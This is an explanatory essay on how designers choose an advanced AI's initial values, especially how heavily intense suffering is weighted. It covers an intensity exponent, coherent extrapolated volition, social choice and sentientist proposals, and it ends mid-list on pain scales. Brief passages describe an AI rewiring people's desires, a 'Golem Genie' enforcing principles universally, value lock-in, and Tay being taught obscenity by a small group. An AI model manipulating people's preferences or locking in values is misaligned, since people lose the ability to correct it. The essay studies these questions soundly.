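# Choosing the initial values of an advanced AI system, and how much weight to give intense suffering

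## The value choices an AI's designers make before it acts

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in the world ranks outcomes, at least implicitly, when it does one thing rather than another. Part of the ranking depends on facts, such as how many people a drug will reach. The rest depends on value choices, which are decisions about what the system should treat as good or bad, and by how much, that evidence alone can't settle. A system's initial values are the values it has when it begins to act, or the procedure it has for finding them. Some of the hardest value choices concern suffering. Designers have to decide how much worse agony is than discomfort, whose suffering counts and for how much, and how suffering compares with happiness. Moral philosophers have disputed these questions since Jeremy Bentham's time in the eighteenth century.

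Suppose an AI system distributes painkillers for a regional health service and has one shipment left. It can send the shipment to a hospital where five people are in agony with kidney stones, or to pharmacies where a hundred people have mild headaches. The five need much larger doses, so the shipment cannot cover both groups. Either way, the drug removes one hour of pain from each person it reaches, and nobody suffers lasting harm. On a scale of how strong the pain feels, the agony scores 10 and each headache scores 1.

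The hospital has 5 patients with pain of strength 10, and the pharmacies serve 100 people with headaches of strength 1. A designer who multiplies strength by the number of people gets 50 for the hospital and 100 for the pharmacies, and so puts the headaches first. A second designer, who thinks badness rises faster than strength, squares each strength score before multiplying. This gives 500 for the hospital and 100 for the pharmacies, so the hospital comes first. The hospital takes priority whenever the scores are raised to a power above about 1.3. The two designers agree on every fact in the case, and more medical data would not tell them which power to use.

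### One formula for the choices

A single expression for the value, V, of an outcome has a place for each of these choices:

V = sum over beings of p × r × (H − w × sum over hours of s^k)

A system that used it would estimate V for each thing it could do and pick the highest. The symbols have everyday counterparts.

- p is the probability that a being is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything at all: close to 1 for a neighbour, a good deal lower for the snail on her lettuce.
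- r is the being's moral weight, the factor by which one multiplies its welfare to compare it with a human's. Someone who would spare one child a fright from fireworks rather than two dogs, but would switch for three dogs, gives a dog an r between a third and a half.
- H is the being's happiness over the period, which a good dinner with friends adds to.
- s is the intensity of its suffering in a given hour, how bad the experience feels at the time, apart from how long it lasts. A dull backache can fill a whole day and still have a low s.
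- k is the intensity exponent, the power to which one raises intensity to get moral badness. With k at 1, an hour of toothache at intensity 6 is as bad as six hours at intensity 1. With k at 2 it is as bad as thirty-six.
- w is the suffering weight, the number of units of happiness that it takes to balance one unit of suffering. Someone who would put up with an hour of mild headache only in return for three units of happiness has a w of 3.

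In the painkiller case, the designers disagree only because they choose different values of k. The two groups differ in s, but both designers accept the same scores for it, and p, r, H and w are the same for both groups. Small changes to the case make other variables matter. If k stays at 2 but the five patients are pigs at a veterinary clinic, with r at 0.1 and no doubt about their sentience, the 500 falls to 50 and treating the headaches scores higher again. If the alternative to treating five people is instead a free concert that gives a thousand people one unit of happiness each, the concert scores 1,000, and treating the patients scores 500 with w at 1 or 1,500 with w at 3.

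The effect of w depends on k. An hour at intensity 1 counts as one unit of suffering whatever k is. An hour at intensity 10 counts as 10^k units, so it takes w × 10^k units of happiness to balance it. If k is 2, even a designer who sets w to 1, intending to treat happiness and suffering equally, requires 100 units of happiness to balance each hour of agony at intensity 10. Scoring pain from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 would also change what w means.

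People who have thought hard about trading suffering for happiness still disagree widely. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord would accept a day of torture in return for ten years of happy life, which Tomasik would "vehemently refuse". Ord's answer gives the day of torture no more weight than about 3,650 happy days, while Tomasik's gives it more. Tomasik also acknowledges that people who use a theory based on pleasure and pain can treat a very painful experience as being as negative as their outlook suggests.

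His own answer leans towards a suffering-focused view, one that gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Someone with such a view can set w or k high. A more radical option is a lexical threshold, a level of suffering so bad that no amount of suffering below it counts as worse. No finite k has that effect. With k at 2, for example, five people in agony outweigh four hundred headaches, but 501 headaches outweigh them.

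### What a user of the formula takes for granted

Anyone who ranks outcomes by V has accepted several moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure net of pain, into eleven claims, and a person could consistently accept some of them and reject others. V keeps most of them. Only feelings count. An outcome's value is the sum of the values of its parts (a form of aggregation, the combining of many individuals' welfare or views into one ranking), and the total matters rather than the average. V also doesn't favour the worst off as such. Ten hours of pain at intensity 3 count the same whether one person has them all or ten people have an hour each, because k gives extra weight to bad hours, not to people whose lives go badly.

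Adding up different people's welfare requires measuring it on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. If Jones wants something done and Smith wants it left undone, an observer can learn what each prefers by offering them choices, but no choice either makes will reveal whose wish is stronger. Pleasure and pain raise the same problem, since one patient's 10 on a pain scale may be another's 7. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and all have drawn criticism.

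A deeper objection is that harms to different people do not add up even if one can measure them. Taurek (1977) wrote in *Should the numbers count?* that "suffering is not additive in this way": many people's minor headaches never amount to anyone's having a migraine. On this view, a hundred headaches cannot outweigh kidney stones, whatever k is. But Taurek also held that five deaths are no worse than the death of one other person. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz, 2022) shows that "at least as good as" is then not transitive. In one example, a dose of medicine could save either Betty, who needs all of it, or both Aaron and Alex, who need half each. If numbers do not count, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. Yet saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron and throwing half the dose away, because it is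 better for Alex and worse for nobody.

Ordinary numbers never follow that pattern, so no single score can represent Taurek's ranking. Some philosophers reply that wasting half a dose makes the Aaron-only option worse than saving Betty, which would restore the order. Muñoz answers that the conflict returns in a case where every option in the chain wastes part of the drug. His own solution gives each outcome a list of values, one per person, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This is coherent, but a machine that followed it would treat nearly every real allocation as a tie, at least for harms of similar size, because nearly every one leaves someone worse off. Chappell (2025), in *Separate people have independent value*, reverses the complaint, arguing that only those who count five people's torture as five times as bad as one person's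 fully respect the fact that they are separate people.

Deontologists, who defend rights and duties, have a different objection, which is that V has no term for how an outcome comes about. If the painkiller system could get a second shipment by lying to a supplier, the lie would matter only through the feelings it caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) classifies deontologists as opponents of consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend only on consequences. Many of them believe in constraints, which McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden the intentional killing of an innocent person in every case, while other deontologists allow breaking a constraint if that is the only way to avoid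 catastrophe.

Designers could partly meet this objection by first ruling out forbidden actions and then ranking the rest by V. This would not settle the painkiller case, because neither delivery violates anyone's rights. Both would be permitted, so somebody would still have to choose k.

Pluralists think that V leaves out most of what matters. Friendship, knowledge and freedom seem to have value beyond the pleasure they bring, which is why many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that gave them perfectly convincing pleasant illusions. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* (2025), the legal philosopher John Tasioulas calls for an ethics of AI built on "pluralism, processes and participation". In an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argued that procedures matter as well as results, and that taking part in decisions belongs to human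 well-being. Designers can add terms for knowledge or freedom to a formula, though they then have more weights to choose. Participation is harder to add, because a machine that computed the ideal amount and handed it out would not give people the role in decisions that Tasioulas calls for.

### Counting preferences instead of feelings

Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, also judges a machine by its consequences but defines good consequences differently. He argues that designers should prefer preference utilitarianism, which holds that what is good is for beings to get what they want. He sets pleasure and pain aside because he sees no way to define them for an arbitrary agent without falling back on preferences. He rejects rule-based ethics for machines for two reasons. First, its defenders rely on a distinction between what an agent causes directly and what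 it causes indirectly or merely allows, and he doubts that anyone can define this distinction for a machine that may not think in causal chains. Second, the people affected by a machine care about what it does to them, not whether its intentions are good.

Oesterheld's main positive argument is that a machine that fulfils preferences will not do what nobody wants. This is his reply to the usual objection to a moral principle for machines, which is that applying it strictly would lead to an outcome nobody wants. He argues, for example, that people who want to govern themselves will go on doing so unless other preferences outweigh theirs.

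Designing an AI to satisfy people's preferences still requires a value choice about which preferences count. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) observe that a powerful machine might satisfy more desires by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a world that suits their current desires. People today would object to the rewiring, but whether their objection outweighs the desires satisfied afterwards depends on whether designers count only existing preferences or future ones too. Some existing preferences are also poor guides, since a person may want to drink a glass of acid believing it is beer. The common remedy is to count what people would want if they were better informed, an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky extended to all of humanity in his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Tomasik favours some such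 correction but concedes that there are many ways to make it, which may give very different results.

Oesterheld places moral standing on a continuous scale, with humans above mice and mice above bacteria, because any sharp threshold would give very different standing to two nearly identical creatures. Designers who use such a scale still have to choose how much weight each kind of entity gets. Tomasik tentatively suggests that it is better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. Few people would disagree, but the figure of ten million does not come from any measurement of mice or thermostats.

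### Language models without a formula

Today's language models learn from text and from further training on how to respond. Nobody has written V, or anything like it, into them, but their answers still imply trade-offs. A model that would send the shipment to the hospital has answered as if k were above 1.3, assuming that its answers fit any sum at all. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the choices of larger models increasingly fit a single scale of value. However, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Designers who decline to pick a k leave the choice to the training process, and possibly to the order in which a question lists the options.

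### In what sense the choices are subjective

Whether the choice of k is a matter of taste depends on a dispute about the nature of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the facts are objective. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates objectivity with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone believes, and everyone could be wrong about that, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price.

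A realist of this kind thinks the claim that agony is a hundred times as bad as a mild headache is true regardless of human attitudes, like a fact about carbon. Some anti-realists think it is true but depends on human attitudes, as a price does. Others deny that it is true, either because moral judgements express feelings and do not aim at truth, or because they aim at truth but nothing in the world makes them true.

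Neither realists nor anti-realists can tell the designers exactly what k should be. If moral facts are objective, everyone can be wrong about them, and a realist has no guarantee of finding them. A realist designer therefore faces moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral view is right, and measuring the patients' pain more carefully does not remove it. An anti-realist who looks to attitudes has to decide whose attitudes count, because people's attitudes differ. Anti-realism still does not make every k equally good. An anti-realist can criticise a designer whose k rests on a false idea of what kidney stones feel like, or conflicts with everything else the designer cares about.

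Anti-realists often cite deep moral disagreement as evidence for their view. Some realists reply that most moral disputes stem from self-interest or from disagreement about ordinary facts. This may well explain much of the disagreement over intense suffering, since few people who set policy on it have recently felt the worst of it. But it cannot explain why the two designers in the painkiller case disagree, since they agree on the facts and have nothing to gain.

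Oesterheld rejects moral realism and instead compares ethics to mathematics. Mathematicians once took many statements for granted because they looked beyond doubt, and this led to trouble in the foundations of mathematics. They then wrote down their basic assumptions as axioms, such as those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, from which the statements of classical mathematics follow. Ethics needs basic assumptions too, he argues, so people should state them openly and look for ones that everybody can accept. He dismisses realism because, he says, nobody can make up facts out of nothing. This is too quick, since realists do not claim to make moral facts up, and several identify them with natural facts that people might discover, as chemists discovered that water is H2O.

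The comparison does not depend on that reason, and it is sound as advice about method, because a designer who writes down k = 2 gives critics a specific choice to dispute. It fails as a guide to choosing the axioms. Oesterheld himself says that an axiom such as the existence of the empty set is hardly open to debate, because every useful set theory needs it. No similar requirement settles the value of k. He also asks that an ethical system be precise, consistent, universal and impartial, but a formula with k = 1 meets those criteria as well as one with k = 2. Mathematicians can also study rival systems of axioms side by side for as long as they like, whereas the painkiller system has to act on one value of k because its only shipment leaves today.

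### Why power raises the stakes

People seldom apply a moral principle strictly. A nurse who believes in helping the greatest number also keeps promises, listens to complaints and makes exceptions, and the nurse in the next town weighs things differently. Oesterheld points out that a very powerful machine, or group of machines, may apply a principle in one precisely defined way. If the painkiller system ran ten thousand districts that faced the same choice on the same day, a k of 1 would leave fifty thousand people in agony. If k should have been 2, no nurses elsewhere would be weighing things differently to offset the mistake.

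Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an extreme case, a "Golem Genie" that accepts one set of moral principles and then enforces it throughout the universe forever. Philosophers have found repugnant implications in every moral theory so far, and Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that enforcing any of them universally would have far-reaching unwanted results. Both the genie's power and its literalness make it dangerous. Such literalness is more plausible in the kind of machine they had in mind, one with an explicit utility function, than in a language model that has absorbed a good deal of common sense from human writing. The argument from power applies to both, since it does not depend on how the machine got its values.

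People can normally correct a bad value choice before it does much harm. Patients complain, voters remove ministers, and a new medical director rewrites the guidelines. As an AI system takes over more of the work, fewer people are in a position to notice and reverse its errors. In the worst case, the result is value lock-in, where people can no longer change the values that shape the future. Designers who take that possibility seriously have reason to care as much about how a system's initial values can change, and who can change them, as about what those values are.

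## Setting the values directly or leaving them to a procedure

The designers of the painkiller system might try to avoid arguing about k. Instead of setting its value themselves, they could give the system a procedure for finding it, such as polling everyone affected and averaging the answers. A procedure seems more modest to designers who distrust their own judgement or doubt their right to impose it.

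*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses why designers might want an AI to act on society's combined views instead of one they pick themselves. They may believe that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. They may also expect a crowd to find better answers than one person would, but that reason requires them to already have a standard for "better", since a crowd's approval of its own answers doesn't show that they are better. Or they may not want to think about ethics and hope that society will do it for them.

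The poll shows why that last hope fails. Suppose each of the hundred people with headaches says that k should be 1, and each of the five with kidney stones says 3. The average is about 1.1, which is below 1.3, so the shipment goes to the pharmacies. But the designers could instead have asked how many hours of mild headache are as bad as one hour of agony. With the same opinions, the two groups would have answered 10 and 1,000. The average would then be about 57, which is above the threshold of 20, so the shipment would go to the hospital. The idea of "the average view" doesn't favour either question, so the designers decide who gets the drug when they word the poll.

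### Coherent extrapolated volition

A poll also records people's mistakes, and CEV is the best-known proposal for a procedure that would correct them. Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, opens with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so in one sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolation is working out that volition from a model of Fred's mind and the facts he lacks.

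CEV applies this to everyone. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would model each living person's mind and estimate how that person's wishes would change under four kinds of improvement:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler one.
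- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the wish once his hatred faded, the killing is not part of his volition.
- They have grown up further together, so that the model includes what people learn from one another and not only what each would conclude alone.

Yudkowsky says that, in principle, the AI is approximating how your opinions would develop if you gained new knowledge, thought for a year and then spent fifty years growing up. A desire counts only if the person who has it would want it to count.

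The AI then has to combine billions of extrapolated wishes, many of which will conflict. It acts only where they cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A weak, self-contradictory preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, consistent one held by 10%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards something specific. It also gives wishes that people today would find incomprehensible less weight as reasons to act than as warnings. If the wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI stops or calls a programmer instead of guessing.

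Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on a later version of the idea, illustrates the rule with two examples. The AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would disagree about them. An AI can't stay out of some disagreements about suffering in this way. If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on k, a painkiller system that therefore does nothing will leave 105 people in pain.

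Yudkowsky changed the rules for combining wishes before any other part of the proposal. Within two days of writing them, he decided that they belonged in a world humanity might later choose rather than in the starting procedure, because requiring broad agreement makes a bad starting rule hard to replace. He left both opinions in the essay, which he described as already obsolete.

### Why Yudkowsky proposed it

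By 2004 Yudkowsky had heard many proposals to give AI a short list of moral principles, and he complained that none of them addressed what would happen if the list was wrong. He thought any list would be wrong, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and a list of ten leaves out the rest. An AI that followed such a list might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He also thought that moral views had improved over the past few thousand years and would go on improving. People once regarded slavery as normal and harmless, and future generations may be as appalled by something people do now, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages, as people today are by slavery. People may also be wrong about how much weight to give agony. If k ought to be much higher than anyone now believes, a system that extrapolates might correct the error, but a system with k fixed at 1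 could not.

His other reasons concern fairness. Programmers have no special right to decide humanity's future, and everyone else would have a motive to fight them for control if they tried. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could tell them to distrust their present selves and ask what they and the rest of the world would want if they knew more. They would have reason to give him the same advice, so he follows it.

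Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers would still have influence. He wrote that their choices "may have a huge impact on the ultimate destiny of the human species", and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." CEV is meant to be only a starting point. The AI first works out what procedure humanity would want in its place, and may then rewrite itself completely. But the starting definition of volition affects the answer. Different reasonable definitions might all lead to the same final procedure, or to several, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky did not know which would happen, and said he would be content with any final procedure that gave people a good place to live.

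Some possible results of leaving values to a procedure would horrify anyone who gives great weight to intense suffering. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only a fifth of people care about others once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The rest might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power do as they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent sentient beings, since they would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because, he says, if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He allows at most an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

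Arbital suggests a more elaborate check. The extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors would get a single vote for or against the result. If they rejected it, the AI would run the procedure again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. This would probably block the torture rule, because the designers had decided in advance that indifference to others disqualifies a wish. That decision is a value choice, and a more substantial one than setting k.

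### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum argues that the designers of any such procedure must decide whose views count (standing), how the AI finds out what those views are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs all three before it can consult anyone. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Had the men refused, no women's votes would have counted against the refusal.

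Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum uses them to show why standing, or whose values an AI takes into account, matters. A robot that learns its values from farm managers may treat animals as badly as factory farms do now, or worse, since it will lack whatever sympathy the farmhands had. A robot that also learns from the animals may find gentler methods, and in the extreme case might conclude that it should let them go. The same question arises on a larger scale for people who don't exist yet. The way designers program self-driving cars can change fuel economy by 13%, and a car that learns only from its passengers has little reason to drive slowly for the sake of people born in 2100.

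The method of measuring values would matter even if the car had to learn from only one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records how she drives will speed, while a car that gives her a questionnaire about how people ought to drive will save energy, and either car's makers could claim to have found her real values. Results vary even more when researchers measure how much people care about the future. A review of 41 studies found annual discount rates, which measure how much people mark down later gains and losses, from −6% to infinity. At −6% a loss next year matters more than the same loss today, and at infinity it doesn't matter at all. Some of that range comes from what was being valued, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the methods.

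A similar problem arises with pain. A patient may give very different answers during a kidney stone attack and a year later when asked how many headaches would be as bad as the attack, so a designer has to decide when to ask.

CEV's defenders would say that extrapolation solves this, because the AI looks for what the environmentalist would think after reflecting on her inconsistency. Baum replies that reflection does not reliably improve people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them, and that humanity should therefore die out. Baum treats this as a clear case of reflection making someone's values worse. Benatar presumably disagrees, and a reader with a strongly suffering-focused view might too. The example still supports Baum's main point, arguably better than he intended,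 because the procedure was supposed to spare the designers from deciding questions like whether Benatar's conclusion is progress or a malfunction.

The simplest problem with aggregation has been known since the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a machine that decides by majority vote between pairs has no winner to act on. It could weigh how strongly each person feels, as Yudkowsky proposes, but that brings back the problem of putting different people's feelings on a common scale. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything, and if two such values conflict, the machine has to weigh one infinitely strong preference against another.

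Other rules fail for different reasons. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, however often they wrote, and a small group soon taught it to be obscene. Baum notes that giving each individual one vote might have prevented this, but that if AI systems had standing, it would give them control, because anyone can copy an AI system a billion times.

An aggregation rule can be especially dangerous when the worst outcomes are far worse than the best ones are good. Arbital mentions a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to the original version, in which each delegate has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to torment everybody else, and each of the others values a good future at 1,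 an empty one at 0 and torment at −100. For each of them, a randomly chosen dictator has an expected value of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. They would be better off with an empty future, so the 1% can demand every resource in return for doing no harm. If the others valued torment at −1,000, the expected value would fall to −9.01. A majority that gives more weight to extreme suffering will therefore concede more to those who threaten to cause it.

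Baum is right that designers cannot avoid making a choice, but he goes too far in concluding that the difference between choosing a procedure and choosing values may be insignificant. He concedes that a procedure can reduce how far designers impose their views, but argues that it often gives the same results as a fixed formula if both count the same beings. That is true at first, but a procedure can later change k if people come to regret setting it at 1, which a fixed formula does not allow. Yudkowsky expects that a procedure could also revise which beings count, and would let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. One objection is that only humans would have a say in that decision. How much the starting choices matter therefore depends on whether different starting points eventually lead to the same values, and nobody has any evidence about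 that.

### Is the choice of procedure arbitrary?

In *CEV*, an essay subtitled "a utilitarian critique", Tomasik makes a harsher charge than Baum's. He says that the set of minds in CEV is "totally arbitrary", so its output is too. He asks why the set should include only humans, and not animals, the dead, people who might have been born but weren't, or machines that want to make paperclips. Even after designers have chosen the minds, there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate them. Human values come from countless accidents of evolution and upbringing, so an algorithm that made one intuition slightly more prominent than another might produce a completely different result.

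He also doubts that reflection leads people to agree. Some non-religious people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree about whether it is wrong. Tomasik would welcome a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but he does not want to add the values of people who would spread life through the universe regardless of the suffering in it, or who want sinners to burn forever. He even thought it possible that a future full of paperclips would contain less suffering than one guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes. He considered CEV almost certain never to happen, because an army or a company that built such an AI would give it the builder's own values.

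One commenter under the essay replied that a partly specified procedure is "not fully arbitrary". CEV settles some things, so it could produce only some of the possible value systems, and the commenter judged this smaller set better than the full one. Another commenter asked what was left of CEV if it didn't specify whose values to extrapolate, how to extrapolate them or how to reconcile them. A designer could reproduce any value system that somebody holds by extrapolating only the values of the people who hold it.

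That retort works against CEV in the abstract but not against the version Yudkowsky proposed, which fixes the set of people as everyone now alive. It is hard to see how an honest extrapolation of everyone alive could end in a universe of paperclips, so the first commenter is right that the procedure rules out a great deal. But it mostly rules out values that no designer would have written in anyway. Some thoughtful people hold that k should be 1, others that it should be much higher, and others that some agony outweighs any number of headaches. CEV's specification excludes none of these views, so a designer who turned to CEV because she couldn't settle k has not narrowed it down.

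"Arbitrary" is also too strong a word for the choice of living humans, because Arbital gives reasons for it. The boundary is simple and includes everyone who could object to the project or withdraw support from it, so people with different values might agree on it before they know what the AI will do. A commenter on that entry doubts that it stands out so clearly. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist could propose counting everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could propose counting future generations. Each proposal has some merit. The designers would have reasons for their choice, but not everyone on the losing side would accept them.

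In a note at the top of the essay, Tomasik says that as of 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems generally. He still thought pure CEV unlikely and worried about what it might conclude, but wrote that cooperation means not getting everything you want "in order to avoid getting nothing at all." This is a change of strategy more than a retraction, since he does not say that the set of minds is any less arbitrary. People can have good reason to accept an arbitrary boundary if the alternative is a fight they would probably lose.

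### Extrapolating every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret asks why only humans should count. He proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI does what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. Anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would have a say, including farm animals, wild animals and possible future digital minds.

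Moret argues for this by comparing ordinary CEV to a CEV that extrapolated only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Men who had thought for long enough might care about women as much as about themselves, but nobody would want to rely on that, because women would have no protection if it turned out to be false. Moret says animals are in that position under ordinary CEV, and that their position is worse than women's would be, given what humans already do to animals for the pleasure of eating them. He thinks the result could be suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history, for instance if people spread wildlife to other planets or ran vast numbers of simulations containing minds able to suffer.

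If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could cheat by filling the world with digital minds that were very easy to please. Moret therefore has it act at each moment on the wishes of the beings that exist at that moment, including new ones as they appear. He believes this would make astronomical suffering almost impossible, since the victims would count as soon as they existed and would want above all for their suffering to stop. But this would protect them only after someone had created them. It would also require the AI to weigh wishes by strength and to compare that strength between beings, such as a pig and a person. If the AI counted only how many beings held each wish, a few beings in torment could lose to many with mild preferences the other way.

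An obvious objection is that Moret assumes what he should prove. CEV is meant to answer moral questions such as whether animals' interests deserve the same standing as humans', and he answers this one before the procedure starts. Arbital argues that if caring about mammals is right, humanity's extrapolated wishes will include caring about them, and the AI will act accordingly. If those wishes don't include it, the case for including mammals was weaker than it looked, and a designer who had included them from the start would have made a mistake that could be permanent.

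This objection would apply equally well to excluding people. A company could extrapolate only its own staff's wishes and argue that those wishes will give everyone else a say if they deserve one. Arbital acknowledges this and instead justifies stopping at humans on the grounds that animals do not sponsor the project and will not get angry if it ignores them. That explains why leaving animals out is safe for the designers, but it does not show that it is fair. Yet the entry includes powerless humans, such as young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because ignoring them would be "jerkish". Moret replies that ignoring animals is jerkish too, and that a few generations ago many people would have felt comfortable leaving out powerless humans.

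So Moret does assume that animals count, but a designer who includes only humans also makes an assumption, and neither can use the procedure to justify theirs. The choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse. Here Arbital has a better argument, that caring about an animal's welfare is different from giving its extrapolated wishes a share of control. Nobody knows what a squirrel would want after the equivalent of fifty years' reflection, and it might be something dreadful. A designer could count the squirrel's pain in full without giving it a vote. Moret thinks the danger is small, because any dreadful plan would have victims, whose wishes would count heavily against it.

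He is less sure that anyone should try to build the system. An AI that tried to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then accidentally misjudge their suffering. An AI that ignored digital minds would be less likely to do this. Pressing for his version against people who prefer ordinary CEV might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

### A formula that counts everything

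A designer could try to avoid deciding which things have standing by giving it to everything and using a formula to work out what each thing wants. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) develops such a formula. Economists usually start with a list of people and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much the person wants it. The physical world contains only particles, so someone has to specify which clumps of them have preferences and what those preferences are.

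He works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change from one moment to the next according to fixed rules. A structure, str, is any pattern on a finite set of cells at some moment, so a mouse would be a structure, but so would half a mouse or a patch of empty floor. A history, h, is everything that ever happens in the world. The first step is to ask how likely it is that a given utility function u describes what a structure wants. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives

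P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

P(str | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen that structure. It is high when the structure is unusually good at maximising u. P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of u before anyone has looked at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler functions. P(str) scales the results so that the probabilities of all the utility functions add up to 1.

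The second step defines the structure's welfare as the average of what all the utility functions say about the history, each weighted by its probability:

welfare of str = sum over all u of P(u | str) × u(h)

The last step adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment. A patch of floor should not distort the total, because its most likely utility function is flat, meaning that it gives every history the same score.

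A toy case shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a mouse has only two candidate functions, one that scores a history 1 if the mouse is warm and 0 if it is cold, and one that always scores 0. Suppose also that an agent who wanted warmth for the mouse would produce this structure with probability 0.09, and an agent who wanted nothing would do so with probability 0.001. If the prior for the warmth function is 0.1, Bayes' theorem gives it a probability of 0.91, and warming the mouse adds 0.91 to the total. If the prior is 0.01, warming the mouse adds only 0.48. The prior therefore changes how much the same mouse counts, as a moral weight would, and Oesterheld says that the priors are "ultimately subjective".

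The scale of each utility function is also unsettled. A mouse that wants to maximise u behaves just like one that wants to maximise 2u, but with 2u it counts for twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld points this out and sets the problem aside, though he mentions that utilities could all run from 0 to 1. That value choice matters a lot to anyone concerned with agony, because it caps how much one being's suffering can count. Someone whose life went from the best possible to unbroken torture would lose 1, and 101 people who each lost a hundredth would together lose more.

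No computer could evaluate Oesterheld's full formula, partly because the prior he suggests is mathematically impossible to compute, so it is hard to check whether the formula gives absurd results. He warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He offers the formula as a first step that others may need to revise or discard.

The formula has no term for the intensity of suffering, so a designer who wanted to give agony extra weight would have to decide where to add it. Some of that weight may be there already. If a patient would accept a hundred hours of headache to escape one hour of kidney stones, her utility function reflects this, and the formula respects it without any k. But her utility function only weighs her own pains against each other, and doesn't determine how her hour of kidney stones compares with somebody else's headaches. Raising the prior for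 utility functions that treat agony as terrible would have an effect, but it would be a kind of cheating, because the prior is supposed to express how plausible it is that a creature has those preferences, not how much the designer sympathises with them.

The simplest place to give intense suffering extra weight is the final sum, where the designer could raise each loss to the power k before adding it to the others. The designer would also have to choose whether to do this before or after averaging over the possible utility functions. Suppose a creature seems equally likely to be losing 10 or nothing. With k at 2, squaring first and then averaging gives 50, while averaging first and then squaring gives 25. For creatures whose feelings are uncertain, such as fish or insects, the order alone could halve how much their agony counts.

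Before applying the exponent k to anyone's pain, the designer also needs a zero point, to tell losses from gains, and a unit, to measure their size. The creature's preferences determine neither, so both have to come from another source. If the designer adds 5 to every value of the creature's utility function, its choices stay the same, but an experience that scored −3 now scores 2 and no longer looks like suffering.

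## Measuring how intense suffering is

The painkiller system scores the patients' agony at 10 and a mild headache at 1, and both designers accept those scores. Before they argue about k, they need to know what the scores mean. The number s should describe how bad a pain feels, independent of any moral view about it. How a system can use s depends on the type of scale.

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by ten minutes.
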